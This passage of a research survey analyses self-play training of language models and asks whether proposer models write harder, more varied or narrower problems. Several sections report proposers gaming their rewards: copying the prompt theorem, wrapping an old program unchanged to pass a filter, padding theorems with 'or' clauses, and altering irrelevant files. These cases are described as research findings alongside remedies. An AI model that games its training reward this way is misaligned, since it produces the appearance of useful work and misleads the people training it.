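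The example also assumes that rewards stay fixed, but the solver should get better at train problems as it practises them, so their reward should fall until tank problems earn more. If the solver can learn both templates, the proposer may alternate between them. A template that the solver can't learn keeps its reward advantage. Concentration is therefore linked to ambiguity. If the solver's answers stay split because a question has no single correct answer, the reward for that question doesn't fall with practice.

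A repetition penalty can stop the concentration if it treats problems from the same template as repeats. R-Zero subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward, which cannot fall below zero. If it put all train problems in one cluster and all tank problems in another, train problems could not stay above 55 per cent of the batch, because beyond that point tank problems would get a higher reward. But the clusters depend on wording, so if the proposer varies the names and phrasing enough, the penalties become tiny and equal, and the odds grow as before.

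Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, identify this weakness and point out that the penalty applies only within a single batch. As a remedy, they keep a memory of earlier questions and compare the programs that would solve them. Dineen and colleagues observed that the range of problems from R-Zero's proposer narrowed within two iterations despite the penalty. They instead block a random part of the vocabulary in each batch so that the proposer can't rely on one fixed wording.

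The evidence from Absolute Zero is less direct. Chae and colleagues found that the model's word choices became less random during self-play, and that this happened more slowly when they didn't train the proposer. This fits the argument, but training only one role also means fewer updates, which could slow the change by itself. Zhao and colleagues used recent puzzles as the examples in the proposer's prompt and saw signs of collapse. They also tried rewarding programs that differed from those examples and rewarding unusual inputs or outputs, but neither reward significantly changed performance.

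A more fundamental solution is to reward the proposer for how much its problems improve the solver. SOAR, a method that *CompassPlay* uses for comparison, trains a copy of the solver on a group of generated problems and rewards the proposer if the copy improves on a reference set. This measures usefulness directly but requires a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours.

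*CompassPlay* estimates a problem's usefulness without training a copy of the solver. For each problem, it calculates the direction in which learning the correct solution would push the solver's weights. The proposer gets a higher reward the more closely this direction matches the one that would improve the solver on reference problems. Runs of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours on average.

In an Absolute Zero setup, with 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference, the new reward beat a reward of 1 minus the success rate by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, averaged over three runs of each method. The new reward's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, slightly more than the gain. The reference problems add outside information about mathematics, so the improvement doesn't come only from a better ranking of equally hard puzzles.

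The new reward also had a loophole. In a separate experiment on formal theorem proving, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The proposer could get a good match by writing the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. With a reward based on difficulty, the share fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40. Multiplying the new reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

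### Difficulty on the surface

A proposer can lower the solver's success rate by using a deeper idea or just by presenting the problem more confusingly. If both lower the success rate equally, they earn the same reward, and confusion is often easier to produce. This is a theoretical argument, but several experiments have shown proposers taking shortcuts.

Zhao and colleagues tried to make Absolute Zero's puzzles harder by building new programs from old ones. About half of the time, they gave the proposer one to three earlier programs and told it to write a new program that used all of them. A filter rejected any program that left one out. The new program was supposed to do something further with the result of an earlier program g, but the proposer often wrote one that just returned g(x). That program used g, so it passed the filter, but it was no harder than g.

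The reward did little to discourage copying g. If the solver sometimes failed on g, it would sometimes fail on the copy too, and the proposer would earn a reward without producing anything new. The method brought no significant improvement, and Zhao and colleagues dropped it. They suggest running the code and penalising programs whose result equals g(x). This would stop exact copies, but a program that returned g(x) + 1 would still pass.

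Zhao and colleagues compared the proposer's programs with equivalent programs that the solver reconstructed in induction puzzles. They scored both for cognitive complexity, which rises with features such as branches and nested loops. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 points higher on average. The researchers take this to mean that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted than it needs to be.

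The observation is weak evidence that the reward caused the extra complexity. A single additional branch adds at least one point, so a difference of 0.27 amounts to roughly one extra branch in every four programs. The proposer is also prompted to write puzzles that need long, multi-step reasoning, while the solver only has to write something that works, so the same gap might appear without any reward. Measuring the gap in the untrained model, or tracking how it changed during training, would help separate these explanations.

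The proposer can also adjust difficulty with hints. Zhao and colleagues noticed that comments in the code sometimes explained what a program did, and that variables defined outside the main function sometimes revealed the answer. Removing either kind of hint lowered performance, so they left both in. They suggest that the comments made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. This may help learning, but it also means that a proposer could reach the success rate that earns the highest reward by changing only the hints.

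*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a clearer case, from formal theorem proving. The full system includes a guide, which scores the proposer's problems and so affects its reward. When the researchers removed the guide, the proposer eventually ended up writing theorems with long, complicated conclusions, often made of many statements joined by "or". Proving any one of those statements proves the whole theorem, so a longer list can make the search more confusing without adding deeper mathematics. In another variant, the proposer had no guide and didn't see the unsolved theorems that the system was meant to prove. It still wrote many problems that were hard for the solver, but they didn't help the system prove more of those theorems.

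A guide can block surface difficulty only as well as it can detect it. A stricter check is possible when programs can test the problem. Given a basic prompt, Wei and colleagues' proposer produced superficial one-line bugs that taught the solver little. Wei and colleagues then told it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes, and set a minimum number of files that a bug must alter. Because the proposer could reach that minimum by altering irrelevant files, they also restored each altered file to its correct version, one at a time, and reran the tests. If restoring a file didn't make any failing test pass, the file contributed nothing to the bug, and they rejected the whole proposal.

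## Do the proposed problems get harder as training goes on?

The proposed problems probably do get harder in Absolute Zero, because two fixed models solved fewer of its later puzzles than of its earlier ones. The published trends for R-Zero conflict. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed solver got fewer of the later questions right. Dineen and colleagues reran the method with some changes and found that, after one iteration, the solver's answers to a new question nearly always agreed, which usually means the question is too easy.

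Much of this conflict arises because Huang and colleagues tested only questions that had passed the difficulty filter, while Dineen and colleagues averaged over unfiltered problems.

### Absolute Zero: more complex programs and lower scores

Zhao and colleagues tracked the complexity of the proposer's programs in two ways. The ComplexiPy package calculates cognitive complexity, which adds points for each loop or branch and extra points when one sits inside another. A single loop scores 1, and a loop with an "if" inside it scores 3. Halstead's measures count a program's operators, such as plus signs, and its operands, such as variables and numbers. A long stretch of plain arithmetic therefore scores 0 for cognitive complexity but high on Halstead's measures.

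Both scores rose during training, although neither was part of the proposer's reward. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer learned to set harder puzzles. They also tried rewarding the proposer for complexity, but report that this did not help much.

However, ComplexiPy scores don't always match how hard a program is to reason about. The matrix puzzle that a solver could answer with 20 zeros would score high because it has several nested loops. A three-line loop that repeats a multiplication 200 times would score only 1, but its output would take a long time to work out by hand. The scores might also have risen without any reward for difficulty, because the prompt asks for programs that differ from six stored examples, and adding steps is an easy way to make a program different.

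Chae and colleagues tested this more directly. They collected 800 deduction puzzles, in which the solver predicts a program's output, from different points in Absolute Zero's training. They then had two fixed models answer each puzzle eight times. The first was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no self-play training, and the second was the same model after training with Absolute Zero.

Both models solved fewer of the later puzzles and wrote longer answers to them. The trained model adjusted its answer length to the difficulty more than the untrained one did. Neither model changed during the test, so the lower success rates must come from the puzzles. Mistakes in the answer key can't explain them, because Python supplied the correct outputs.

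This is the best evidence that any of these systems produces harder problems over time, but it covers only one of Absolute Zero's three puzzle types and doesn't show why the later puzzles were harder. Programs with more steps to trace would lower the success rate and lengthen the answers even if they required no new ideas.

### R-Zero: a fixed solver on three sets of questions

Huang and colleagues took 200 filtered questions from each of R-Zero's first three iterations and gave them to four versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. They treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table shows the percentage of questions each version got right.

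| Questions from | Untrained model | Solver after iteration 1 | Solver after iteration 2 | Solver after iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Iteration 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Iteration 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

Huang and colleagues point to the second column of scores, where the iteration 1 solver's score falls from 59 to 47 per cent. They conclude that the proposer is making its questions intrinsically harder.

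The case is weaker than that column suggests, because this solver had just trained on questions from iteration 1, which may explain some of its advantage on the first set. The untrained model had not practised on any of the sets, and its score rose from 48 to 52.5 per cent before falling to 44. With 200 questions in each set, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so the untrained model's overall fall of 4 points could easily be chance, though the trained solver's fall of 12 points is less likely to be.

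The final solver's scores partly test the practice explanation. It had trained on questions from all three iterations, most recently the third, and still scored 10.5 points lower on the third set than on the first. But the pseudo-labels were less accurate in later iterations, so practice on the third set may have helped it less.

The filter also complicates the comparison because it depends on the current solver's answers. As the solver improves, the filter should remove more of the easier questions, even if the proposer keeps writing the same mix. The surviving questions could therefore get harder because of changes in the filter, the proposer, or both.

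The filter also explains why the solver keeps scoring near 50 per cent on its own new questions. The untrained model scored 48 per cent on the first set, the solver from iteration 1 scored 53 per cent on the second, and the solver from iteration 2 scored 45 per cent on the third. These scores are therefore a poor measure of absolute difficulty.

A similar test with more questions gave a clearer result. *π-Play* (2026), which uses self-play to train models that answer questions by searching, sampled 2,000 questions from the proposer after each of three training iterations. A fixed solver from the end of the first iteration scored 57.1 on the first set and 45.1 on the third. With this many questions, chance can't plausibly explain a 12-point drop. However, this solver had trained alongside the first version of the proposer, so it may have had the same practice advantage as R-Zero's solver.

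### Problems that became too easy

Dineen and colleagues trained 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with their version of R-Zero for five iterations. They report "mean difficulty", which is the average agreement among the solver's ten answers, the same measure that R-Zero uses for its filter. Despite the name, higher values mean easier problems.

Between the first and second iterations, average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger one. After that, it levelled off. Both second-iteration averages are well above 0.7, the upper limit of the difficulty band, so the typical new problem was too easy to enter training.

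By the fifth iteration, only 11.8 per cent of the smaller model's problems and 6.4 per cent of the larger model's fell within the band. That left the solver with 946 and 510 problems to train on, out of about 8,000 in each case. Vocabulary dropout, which blocks random words, raised the shares, but only to 15.3 and 17.6 per cent.

The published examples are consistent with this. In one problem from the larger model's fifth iteration, Sarah has five trays that hold 12 cookies each and wants to bake 60 cookies. The question is how many batches she needs if each batch uses all five trays, and the answer is one. The proposer was still prompted to write hard competition problems.

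### What could explain the disagreement?

The two results can both be true. Huang and colleagues' table describes only questions that passed the filter, whereas an average agreement of 0.86 is possible only if the average includes problems the filter would reject. A proposer could write mostly trivial problems while the few that pass the filter get harder with each iteration. The solver would still train on suitable questions, but it would have fewer of them because the filter would discard most of the proposer's output.

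Other systems can similarly hide changes in the proposer's output. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* gives half of the sampling weight to hard problems, which the solver gets right in one or two of eight attempts. Medium problems get 30 per cent and easy ones 20 per cent. These weights stay fixed, so the solver's training mix could look stable even if the proposer's raw output drifts. The researchers measured difficulty before filtering but pooled the results from all 15 iterations, which hides any trend.

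Dineen and colleagues ran five iterations, compared with three in R-Zero's main experiments. This difference can't explain why their findings conflict, because nearly all of the rise in agreement happened between the first and second iterations.

Huang and colleagues tested questions from different iterations on the same solver, but Dineen and colleagues measured agreement among the answers of whichever solver was current. Because their solver changed between the two measurements, agreement could have risen even if the problems had stayed the same. The first round of training probably changes a base model a good deal, since a model with no previous instruction training may give scattered answers even to simple questions. Part of the rise from 0.50 to 0.86 may therefore have come from the solver becoming more consistent.

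Another experiment by Dineen and colleagues suggests that the later problems were not trivial for every model. They took the larger model's problems from the fifth iteration, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new copy of the 4-billion-parameter base model on them. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.1 to 38.2. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets right, so the new copy must sometimes have failed at least some of these. But those failures could have come from badly formatted answers as well as from difficult mathematics.

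To separate the two effects, researchers could give a frozen copy of the first solver the unfiltered problems from every iteration. If its agreement also rose, the problems must have changed. If it stayed at 0.50, the solver's progress would explain the jump.

High agreement among solvers could also come from shared mistakes. Dineen and colleagues give the solvers' answers to eight problems, and all ten answers to each problem were correct. This supports the simpler explanation that the problems were easy. But Dineen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the proposer's mistakes, so they may not be typical.

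An outside answer key for all of the problems would settle this point. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the answer key for their filtered questions. Dineen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check the proposer's answers, which is a different test because the proposer can give a wrong answer to a problem that every solver gets right. Neither group measured difficulty by how often a strong outside model failed to solve the problems. That measure would be most useful for Python puzzles, where the answer key doesn't depend on any model.

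**Grounded and self-consistency rewards.** Problems may get harder when a program checks the answers and easier when agreement among the solver's own answers replaces an outside check. Results from search agents fit the first part. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) describes a proposer that builds questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the relations between them. The proposer received a higher reward when fewer of the solver's answers were correct, and its questions became harder during training. The solver's reward also fell in the later stages, which the researchers attribute partly to the harder questions.

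R-Zero (Huang et al.) also used a self-consistency reward, but its filtered questions appear to have become harder, if anything. A self-consistency reward alone is therefore not enough to make all the questions that reach the solver easier.

Comparing Absolute Zero with R-Zero can't isolate the effect of grounding either, because the two systems use different subjects, prompts, starting models and filters, and their proposers earn the most at different success rates. According to *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the proposer influences the solver only through the pool of training problems, and the solver influences the proposer only through the proposer's reward. The filter decides which problems enter the pool, so it acts on the first link, separately from the reward. A fair test of grounding would change how the system scores answers but keep everything else the same, including the filter.

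Chae and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison when they tried Absolute Zero with a reward like R-Zero's, but they didn't report whether it changed the difficulty of the puzzles.

**Changes to the training recipe.** Dineen and colleagues changed several parts of R-Zero at once:

| | Huang and colleagues | Dineen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward before the repetition penalty, if a share p of answers agree | 1 − 2 × \|p − ½\| | The smaller of p and 1 − p, or 0 if p is outside 0.3 to 0.7 |
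| Answer the solver trains on | Its own majority answer | The proposer's stated answer |
| Batch size for the proposer | 128 | 16 |
| Batch size for the solver | 128 | 8 |
| Training steps per iteration | 5 for the proposer, 15 for the solver | 6 for the proposer, 20 for the solver |

Dineen and colleagues' new reward could make it harder for the proposer to recover once its problems are too easy. The original reward is 0.4 when eight of ten answers agree and 0.2 when nine agree, so training can still favour a slightly harder problem over a trivial one. Under the new formula, a problem earns 0 whether eight, nine or all ten answers agree.

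Each GRPO group here contains four proposals. If only 11.8 per cent of proposals fall within the band, all four will fall outside it about 61 per cent of the time (0.882⁴). At 6.4 per cent, this happens about 77 per cent of the time. All four then get a reward of 0, so training can't favour the better ones. This might explain why the problems stayed easy, but not why they became easy, since the smaller model's average agreement began in the middle of the band.

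The smaller batches might have contributed by making each update noisier. Training the solver on the proposer's answers could also have contributed, because it changes which answers the solver learns to repeat. No experiment changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear from the results which, if any, was responsible.

In an appendix, Dineen and colleagues discuss easy problems for which the proposer stated a wrong answer and all ten solvers gave the right one. In one, John has 50 dollars and buys a 10-dollar ice cream, and the proposer answers that he still has 50. They write that such problems earn the proposer the maximum reward because no solver reproduces its wrong answer. But under their formula, a problem on which all ten solvers agree earns nothing.

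The two descriptions can't both be true of the same training run. If the appendix is right, the proposer could get the highest reward by writing an easy problem and giving the wrong answer to it, which would push agreement up and explain the sudden change. The drift would then come from an error in this particular reward and would be little evidence about self-consistency rewards in general. If the formula is right, the cause remains unknown. Dineen and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could check which reward the code calculates and repeat the run with R-Zero's original one.

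## Do the proposed problems become less varied?

Absolute Zero's puzzles became more varied during training, according to both measures Zhao and colleagues tracked. But Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's proposer settled into a narrow range of questions within two iterations. The two groups measured variety differently, though, and a set of problems can become more varied on one measure and less varied on another.

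### What the measures count

Self-BLEU measures how much wording the questions in a set share. It compares each question with the others using BLEU, the same measure used in R-Zero's repetition penalty, and averages the results. A lower score means more varied wording. Like the penalty, Self-BLEU doesn't detect repetition when questions ask for the same calculation in different words.

The Vendi score estimates how many different kinds of item a set contains. The calculation starts with a table of how similar each item is to every other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table's eigenvalues, divided by the number of items, add up to 1 and act as the shares of the different kinds. If λ stands for each of these shares, then:

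Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Suppose a set contains three questions. If all three are unrelated, each share is a third and the score is 3. If all three are identical, the only share is 1 and the score is 1. If two are identical and the third is unrelated, the shares are two thirds and one third, and the score is about 1.9.

The result depends on how researchers measure similarity. Dineen and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* compares the words and two-word phrases in the problems. "Tom buys six apples" and "Ana purchases half a dozen pears" share no words, so they would count as two kinds of problem under a word-based measure. Their similarity score would probably be much higher with embeddings.

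The novelty rate is the share of questions that differ enough in meaning from every question in earlier iterations. Dineen and colleagues set the threshold at a cosine distance of 0.3, where 0 means the same meaning. The measure doesn't compare questions within an iteration, so a proposer that wrote the same new question a thousand times in one iteration would have a novelty rate of 100 per cent.

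Policy entropy measures how unpredictably the proposer chooses each next token (a word or part of a word). It does not measure how varied the problems are, because a proposer can choose names and numbers unpredictably and still write only one kind of problem.

Zhao and colleagues used two measures of variety suited to programs. For program edit distance, they represented each program as a tree of loops, conditions and operations, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. They averaged this distance between each new program and the six examples in the proposer's prompt. Answer diversity measures how rare a puzzle's output is among all past puzzles. If a tenth of them had the output "True", a new puzzle with that output would score 0.9.

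Epiplexity estimates how much structure a model can learn from the text of the questions. Dineen and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the base model to predict the questions token by token. They recorded its error on each batch before it trained on that batch, and trained it until it stopped improving. Epiplexity is the gap between the early errors and the final ones, in bits per token. If every question were the same, the copy would learn it almost at once and the gap would be small. Random strings should also score low, because training can't make new ones predictable. A high score doesn't guarantee that solving the questions is useful practice, because epiplexity measures only their text.

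### Absolute Zero: more variety without a reward for it

Program edit distance and answer diversity both rose during Absolute Zero's training, although neither was part of the reward. The proposer's prompt does include an instruction to write something different from the six examples.

The two scores could also have risen for reasons other than new ideas. Turning a tree with 40 elements into one with 100 takes at least 60 additions, however similar the two programs are in purpose. Because the programs also became more complex, greater length may explain part of the rise in edit distance. Longer outputs also raise answer diversity, because many programs return "True" but few return the same list of 16 numbers. In the published matrix puzzle, giving the same program a list of 21 items instead of 20 changes the output. A proposer could therefore reuse one program with different inputs and still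 score well for answer diversity.

Zhao and colleagues tried two rewards for variety, which used similar measures, and neither significantly changed performance. They tested several ways of combining these rewards with the main one, and simple addition gave the most stable training. The puzzles may already have been varied enough, or the rewards may have encouraged differences that didn't matter for learning.

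The choice of examples in the prompt seems to have mattered more. Zhao and colleagues saw a "potential collapse" when they favoured recent puzzles. They give no measurements of it, but a feedback loop is a plausible cause. If the proposer writes several puzzles about sorting lists, its next prompt will contain mostly those, and its next puzzles may resemble them. Sampling from the whole buffer keeps older and different puzzles in the prompts.

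In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed the past puzzles and gave the proposer a fixed prompt for its deduction and abduction tasks. After training, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 33.1 in mathematics and 54.4 in coding, compared with 38.4 and 55.2 for the full method. They suggest that the past puzzles helped by increasing diversity, but they report only benchmark scores for this version, so that explanation is untested.

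### Writing problems during training or beforehand

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compared arithmetic problems that a proposer wrote during training with a set written in advance. The proposer wrote one problem at a time, and its reward favoured problems on which the solver's answers partly agreed. For the comparison set, the model wrote 16 problems for each of 400 requests, or 6,400 in total. The prompt specified a wide range of difficulty.

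The problems generated during training were more varied than those in the prewritten set. Chen and colleagues judged this from a plot made with principal component analysis, which compresses many features of each problem into a few dimensions. The solver also learned less from the prewritten set. They suggest that models struggle to follow an instruction such as "generate diverse", and do better with a measurable target based on the solver's results.

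However, the two sets also differed in their prompts and in how many problems the model wrote at once, and either difference could have affected variety regardless of the proposer's reward. In the same experiments, the untrained model scored 79.1 per cent on three-digit multiplication. After training, the solver reached 93.4 per cent when the proposer received no updates of its own and 94.8 per cent when the proposer was updated every five steps, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on training the proposer separately, although the proposer still changed as the solver learned because the two roles shared weights.

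The comparison also combines problems from different stages of training. For example, one published problem from the start is 563 + 247 − 189, and one from step 20 is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. A proposer that wrote only one kind of problem at each stage could still produce a varied set over the whole run. The plot is therefore better evidence that the problems changed over time than that the solver received varied problems at any one stage.

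### R-Zero: variety stopped changing early

Dineen and colleagues also measured variety over the five iterations in which they found that most problems became too easy. Policy entropy, the Vendi score and epiplexity all settled near their final levels after the first or second iteration. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout, so a researcher monitoring only those two would have missed the early change. Li and colleagues use the term "diversity illusion" for a related problem, in which questions look new but repeat ones from earlier iterations.

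These results are better evidence that variety stopped changing than of how much variety the proposer lost. Each iteration trains the proposer before it writes the solver's questions, so even the first scores come from a proposer that has had some training. Dineen and colleagues don't report the same scores for the untrained proposer or for human-written questions, either of which would help show whether the early scores were already low.

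Dineen and colleagues also calculated a cumulative Vendi score for all the questions written so far. If later iterations only repeated the first, this score would barely change. Between the first and fifth iterations, it rose only from 40.0 to 42.2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, but from 44.6 to 52.1 with the 4-billion-parameter model. About a third of the smaller model's increase came in the last iteration. They describe both models' scores as levelling off after the second or third iteration, but that fits the larger model better than the smaller one.

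The proposer may have stopped changing because most of its questions fell outside the difficulty band and so received no reward under the published formula. In that case, it would have stalled rather than kept narrowing its questions to increase its reward.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's outputs less random without self-play. Dineen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on GSM8K, a fixed collection of school mathematics problems, and its policy entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 over 100 steps. In ordinary training, this makes the model's answers more alike but doesn't change the questions. A similar effect on the proposer in self-play can narrow the range of problems the solver trains on.

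### Vocabulary dropout

Dineen and colleagues tried to prevent this with vocabulary dropout, which bars the proposer from using a random part of its vocabulary in each batch. Every token has a fixed chance of remaining available, either 75 or 85 per cent, except those needed to format the question and answer, which are never barred. The method sets each barred token's probability to zero, so the proposer can't use that token however strongly training has favoured it.

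Suppose a template the proposer often uses needs 20 different tokens, none of them exempt. If each has a 75 per cent chance of being available, all 20 will be available in only about one batch in 300. The proposer could learn to replace one missing word with another, but the next batch will bar a different set of tokens, so it can't rely on any fixed wording.

A simpler approach would be to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. But at temperatures of 1.5 and above, the proposer couldn't write enough valid questions to fill a batch.

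With 75 per cent of the vocabulary available, dropout improved every measure of variety. Self-BLEU fell by about half, the novelty rate was 1.5 to 2 times as high, and epiplexity rose by about 35 per cent. The Vendi score within each iteration was higher by about 15 kinds of question. The questions in the fifth iteration also used 36 per cent more distinct tokens with the smaller model and 52 per cent more with the larger one, even though there were fewer valid questions.

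The published examples suggest that dropout added detail to the questions. One baseline question is how many apple trees fit in a rectangular field if the rows are 5 metres apart and each holds three trees. With dropout, one question is how many of the 120 items at a bake sale are granola bars if half are sugar cookies and four fifths of the rest are oat cakes. The second question is still far from the competition mathematics specified in the prompt. Dineen and colleagues chose the dropout examples from questions that the solver usually got right, so harder ones may be missing.

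They also tested dropout separately for the questions the proposer writes during its own training and for those it later writes for the solver. The table shows the results with 75 per cent of the vocabulary available. The solver scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations.

| Model and use of dropout | Vendi score, iteration 1 | Vendi score, iterations 1–5 combined | Solver's average score |
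|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 44.6 | 52.1 | 38.3 |
| 4B, proposer training only | 46.1 | 55.7 | 37.4 |
| 4B, writing for the solver only | 59.7 | 64.3 | 37.8 |
| 4B, both | 61.5 | 70.2 | 36.5 |
| 8B, none | 40.0 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| 8B, proposer training only | 41.9 | 46.1 | 41.8 |
| 8B, writing for the solver only | 52.9 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| 8B, both | 51.1 | 57.2 | 43.8 |

Most of the extra variety was already present in the first iteration. With dropout in both stages, the smaller model's Vendi score was 16.9 points above the baseline in iteration 1 and 18.1 points above it by the end. The larger model's gap grew more, from 11.1 to 15.0 points, which is better evidence that dropout also kept the proposer changing.

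Most of the extra variety also depended on barring tokens while the proposer wrote questions for the solver. Using dropout only in the proposer's training raised the final Vendi score by about 4 points for each model. The proposer learned to write somewhat more varied questions, but it went back to a fairly narrow range once it could use its full vocabulary.

With the larger model, dropout in both stages raised the solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8. The untrained model scored 38.9, so R-Zero without dropout had barely improved it.

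More than four fifths of that 4.4-point gain came from AMC and two years of AIME, three competition tests with only 100 questions in total. Each of these tests counts as much towards the average as GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions. Counting every question equally would reduce the gain to about 2.2 points. The improvement on OlympiadBench is more convincing, because that test has 910 questions and the solver's score rose from 23.1 to 27.7.

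Dropout had mixed effects on the smaller model's solver. With 85 per cent of the vocabulary available, its average rose from 38.3 to 39.3, but only because of the 40-question AMC test; the average across the other five benchmarks fell slightly. With 75 per cent available, the solver's average fell to 36.5, even though the questions were much more varied. Dineen and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to work around missing words.

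The larger model's results don't closely follow the Vendi score either. Using dropout only while writing problems for the solver gave a final Vendi score 9.4 points higher than using it only in proposer training, but the solver's average was just 0.4 points higher. If variety did help, the Vendi score doesn't measure the useful part of it very well.

Results from two other methods support the same conclusion. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov are designed to preserve policy entropy by limiting the updates that reduce it most. KL-Cov adds a penalty to the tokens most responsible, and Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of such tokens out of the update. Dineen and colleagues applied each method to the proposer. The larger model's solver averaged 41.6 with KL-Cov and 41.5 with Clip-Cov, a gain about half as large as dropout's. But both methods stayed within 2 per cent of the baseline on four measures of the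 questions' structure, including length and the number of distinct numerical values. With the smaller model, KL-Cov lowered the solver's average to 37.0 and Clip-Cov left it almost unchanged at 38.7.

Dropout also had limits beyond model size. When an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver, dropout lowered the solver's average from 38.8 to 37.4. In tests with a small instruction-tuned model, self-play brought no consistent benefit with or without dropout. Gradually restoring the full vocabulary over five iterations worked better. The larger model's solver peaked in the third iteration instead of the fifth, and its scores varied less. This fits the finding that the proposer's variety settled early, which is when a remedy could change the most.

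Forcing a model to avoid common words could make its questions more varied simply by making them less coherent. To check this, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge every question from the final iteration that fell within the difficulty band.

Dropout raised the share of ill-posed questions from about 10 to 24 per cent with the smaller model and from 9 to 21 per cent with the larger one. But the well-posed questions were also more varied than the baseline's, with Vendi scores 11.4 points higher for the smaller model and 7.5 points higher for the larger. Ill-posed questions therefore can't account for all of the extra variety.

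The advantage shrank to 7.1 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger when Dineen and colleagues counted only questions that the proposer had answered correctly. The smaller model's result is easier to interpret because the two sets were almost the same size, with 275 questions from the baseline and 269 from dropout. For the larger model, dropout supplied about twice as many such questions as the baseline, and a larger sample can have a higher Vendi score because it is more likely to include rare kinds of question. Dropout also did better in a separate test, which trained a fresh model on each set of problems.

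### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure variety differently. Even within Absolute Zero, program edit distance rose while Chae and colleagues found that the model's word choices became less random. Both can happen if the model becomes more certain about each word while writing longer programs with more parts.

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found a similar split between measures of variety outside proposer-solver self-play, by repeatedly training GPT-2 on its own text. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24 per cent fewer distinct words, which suggests a loss of variety. But the model also used its most common words less often, so two words picked at random from a sample were only about half as likely to match. This more even use of words suggests a gain in variety. Srivastava recommends reporting several such measures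 together with a separate check on quality.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows why the quality check matters. In its experiments, three models trained repeatedly on their own output became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. The paper also traces some apparent collapses to the software that generates the text. With a fixed random seed, the widely used program vLLM gave every request in a batch the same random draws and repeated those draws in every generation. Training then reinforced the resulting repeated phrases.

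This is a particular risk for R-Zero, whose proposer always receives the same prompt. Absolute Zero is less at risk because its prompts contain different examples each time. Dineen and colleagues also used vLLM, but nothing in their results points to this fault. Their released code would show how they set the seeds.

Coding tasks can also become concentrated on one topic, even though programs may be easier to vary than word problems because a small change to a loop can produce a different calculation. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trained proposers on the same kind of coding task as Absolute Zero, but with a different method. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, a single topic accounted for 67 per cent of the tasks. A change to the training objective reduced this to 54 per cent, and the tasks remained considerably more useful for training than the untrained proposer's.

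In the same work, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model made the tasks more useful but less varied. R-Zero has a penalty of this kind and Absolute Zero doesn't, so from this effect alone, we would expect less variety in Absolute Zero. Its measured variety rose instead, so something else must explain the increase.

A proposer with a buffer and an outside check can also write varied word problems. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* describes a system that writes word problems about mathematical optimisation and checks them with a conventional optimisation program. The wording of 300 problems sampled from its buffer was more varied and less repetitive than that of 300 problems from an existing dataset. The sample combined several iterations, so it doesn't show whether variety rose or fell during training.

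Yu and colleagues still list diversity collapse as an open problem for tasks that have no outside check, such as creative writing. They argue that an unguided proposer favours familiar, tidy tasks over rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

A buffer of past problems gives the proposer examples to differ from and varies its prompt between requests. R-Zero's fixed prompt does neither. When Zhao and colleagues favoured recent examples, they suspected a collapse, which suggests that the buffer must also preserve older kinds of problem.

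*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) gives some further support. Its system keeps a permanent archive of tasks, and the archive's Vendi score rose throughout training, though by smaller amounts over time. But the system also deliberately adapts tasks to be harder or more novel, so the archive may not be the only cause of the increase.

The buffer is the most promising explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect because Absolute Zero and R-Zero also differ in how they check answers, reward the proposer and update its weights. A direct test would be to add past questions to R-Zero's prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the variety of its questions with the original system's. Another would be to remove the examples from Absolute Zero's prompt and repeat its diversity measurements.

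## Does the proposer keep returning to the same topics and skills?

R-Zero's proposer keeps returning to the same topics and skills. Three studies compared its questions by solution method, meaning or field of mathematics, and all found that most fell within a narrow range. There is less evidence for other systems. One proposer that was rewarded for new topics covered more fields as training went on, at least for a while.

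There is also a theoretical reason to expect this repetition. Wei and colleagues argue that in both Absolute Zero and their own system, "tunnel vision" is a dominant strategy for a capable enough proposer. The proposer can stay within one narrow area because the reward depends on difficulty, not variety.

### Why R-Zero's penalty misses repeated skills

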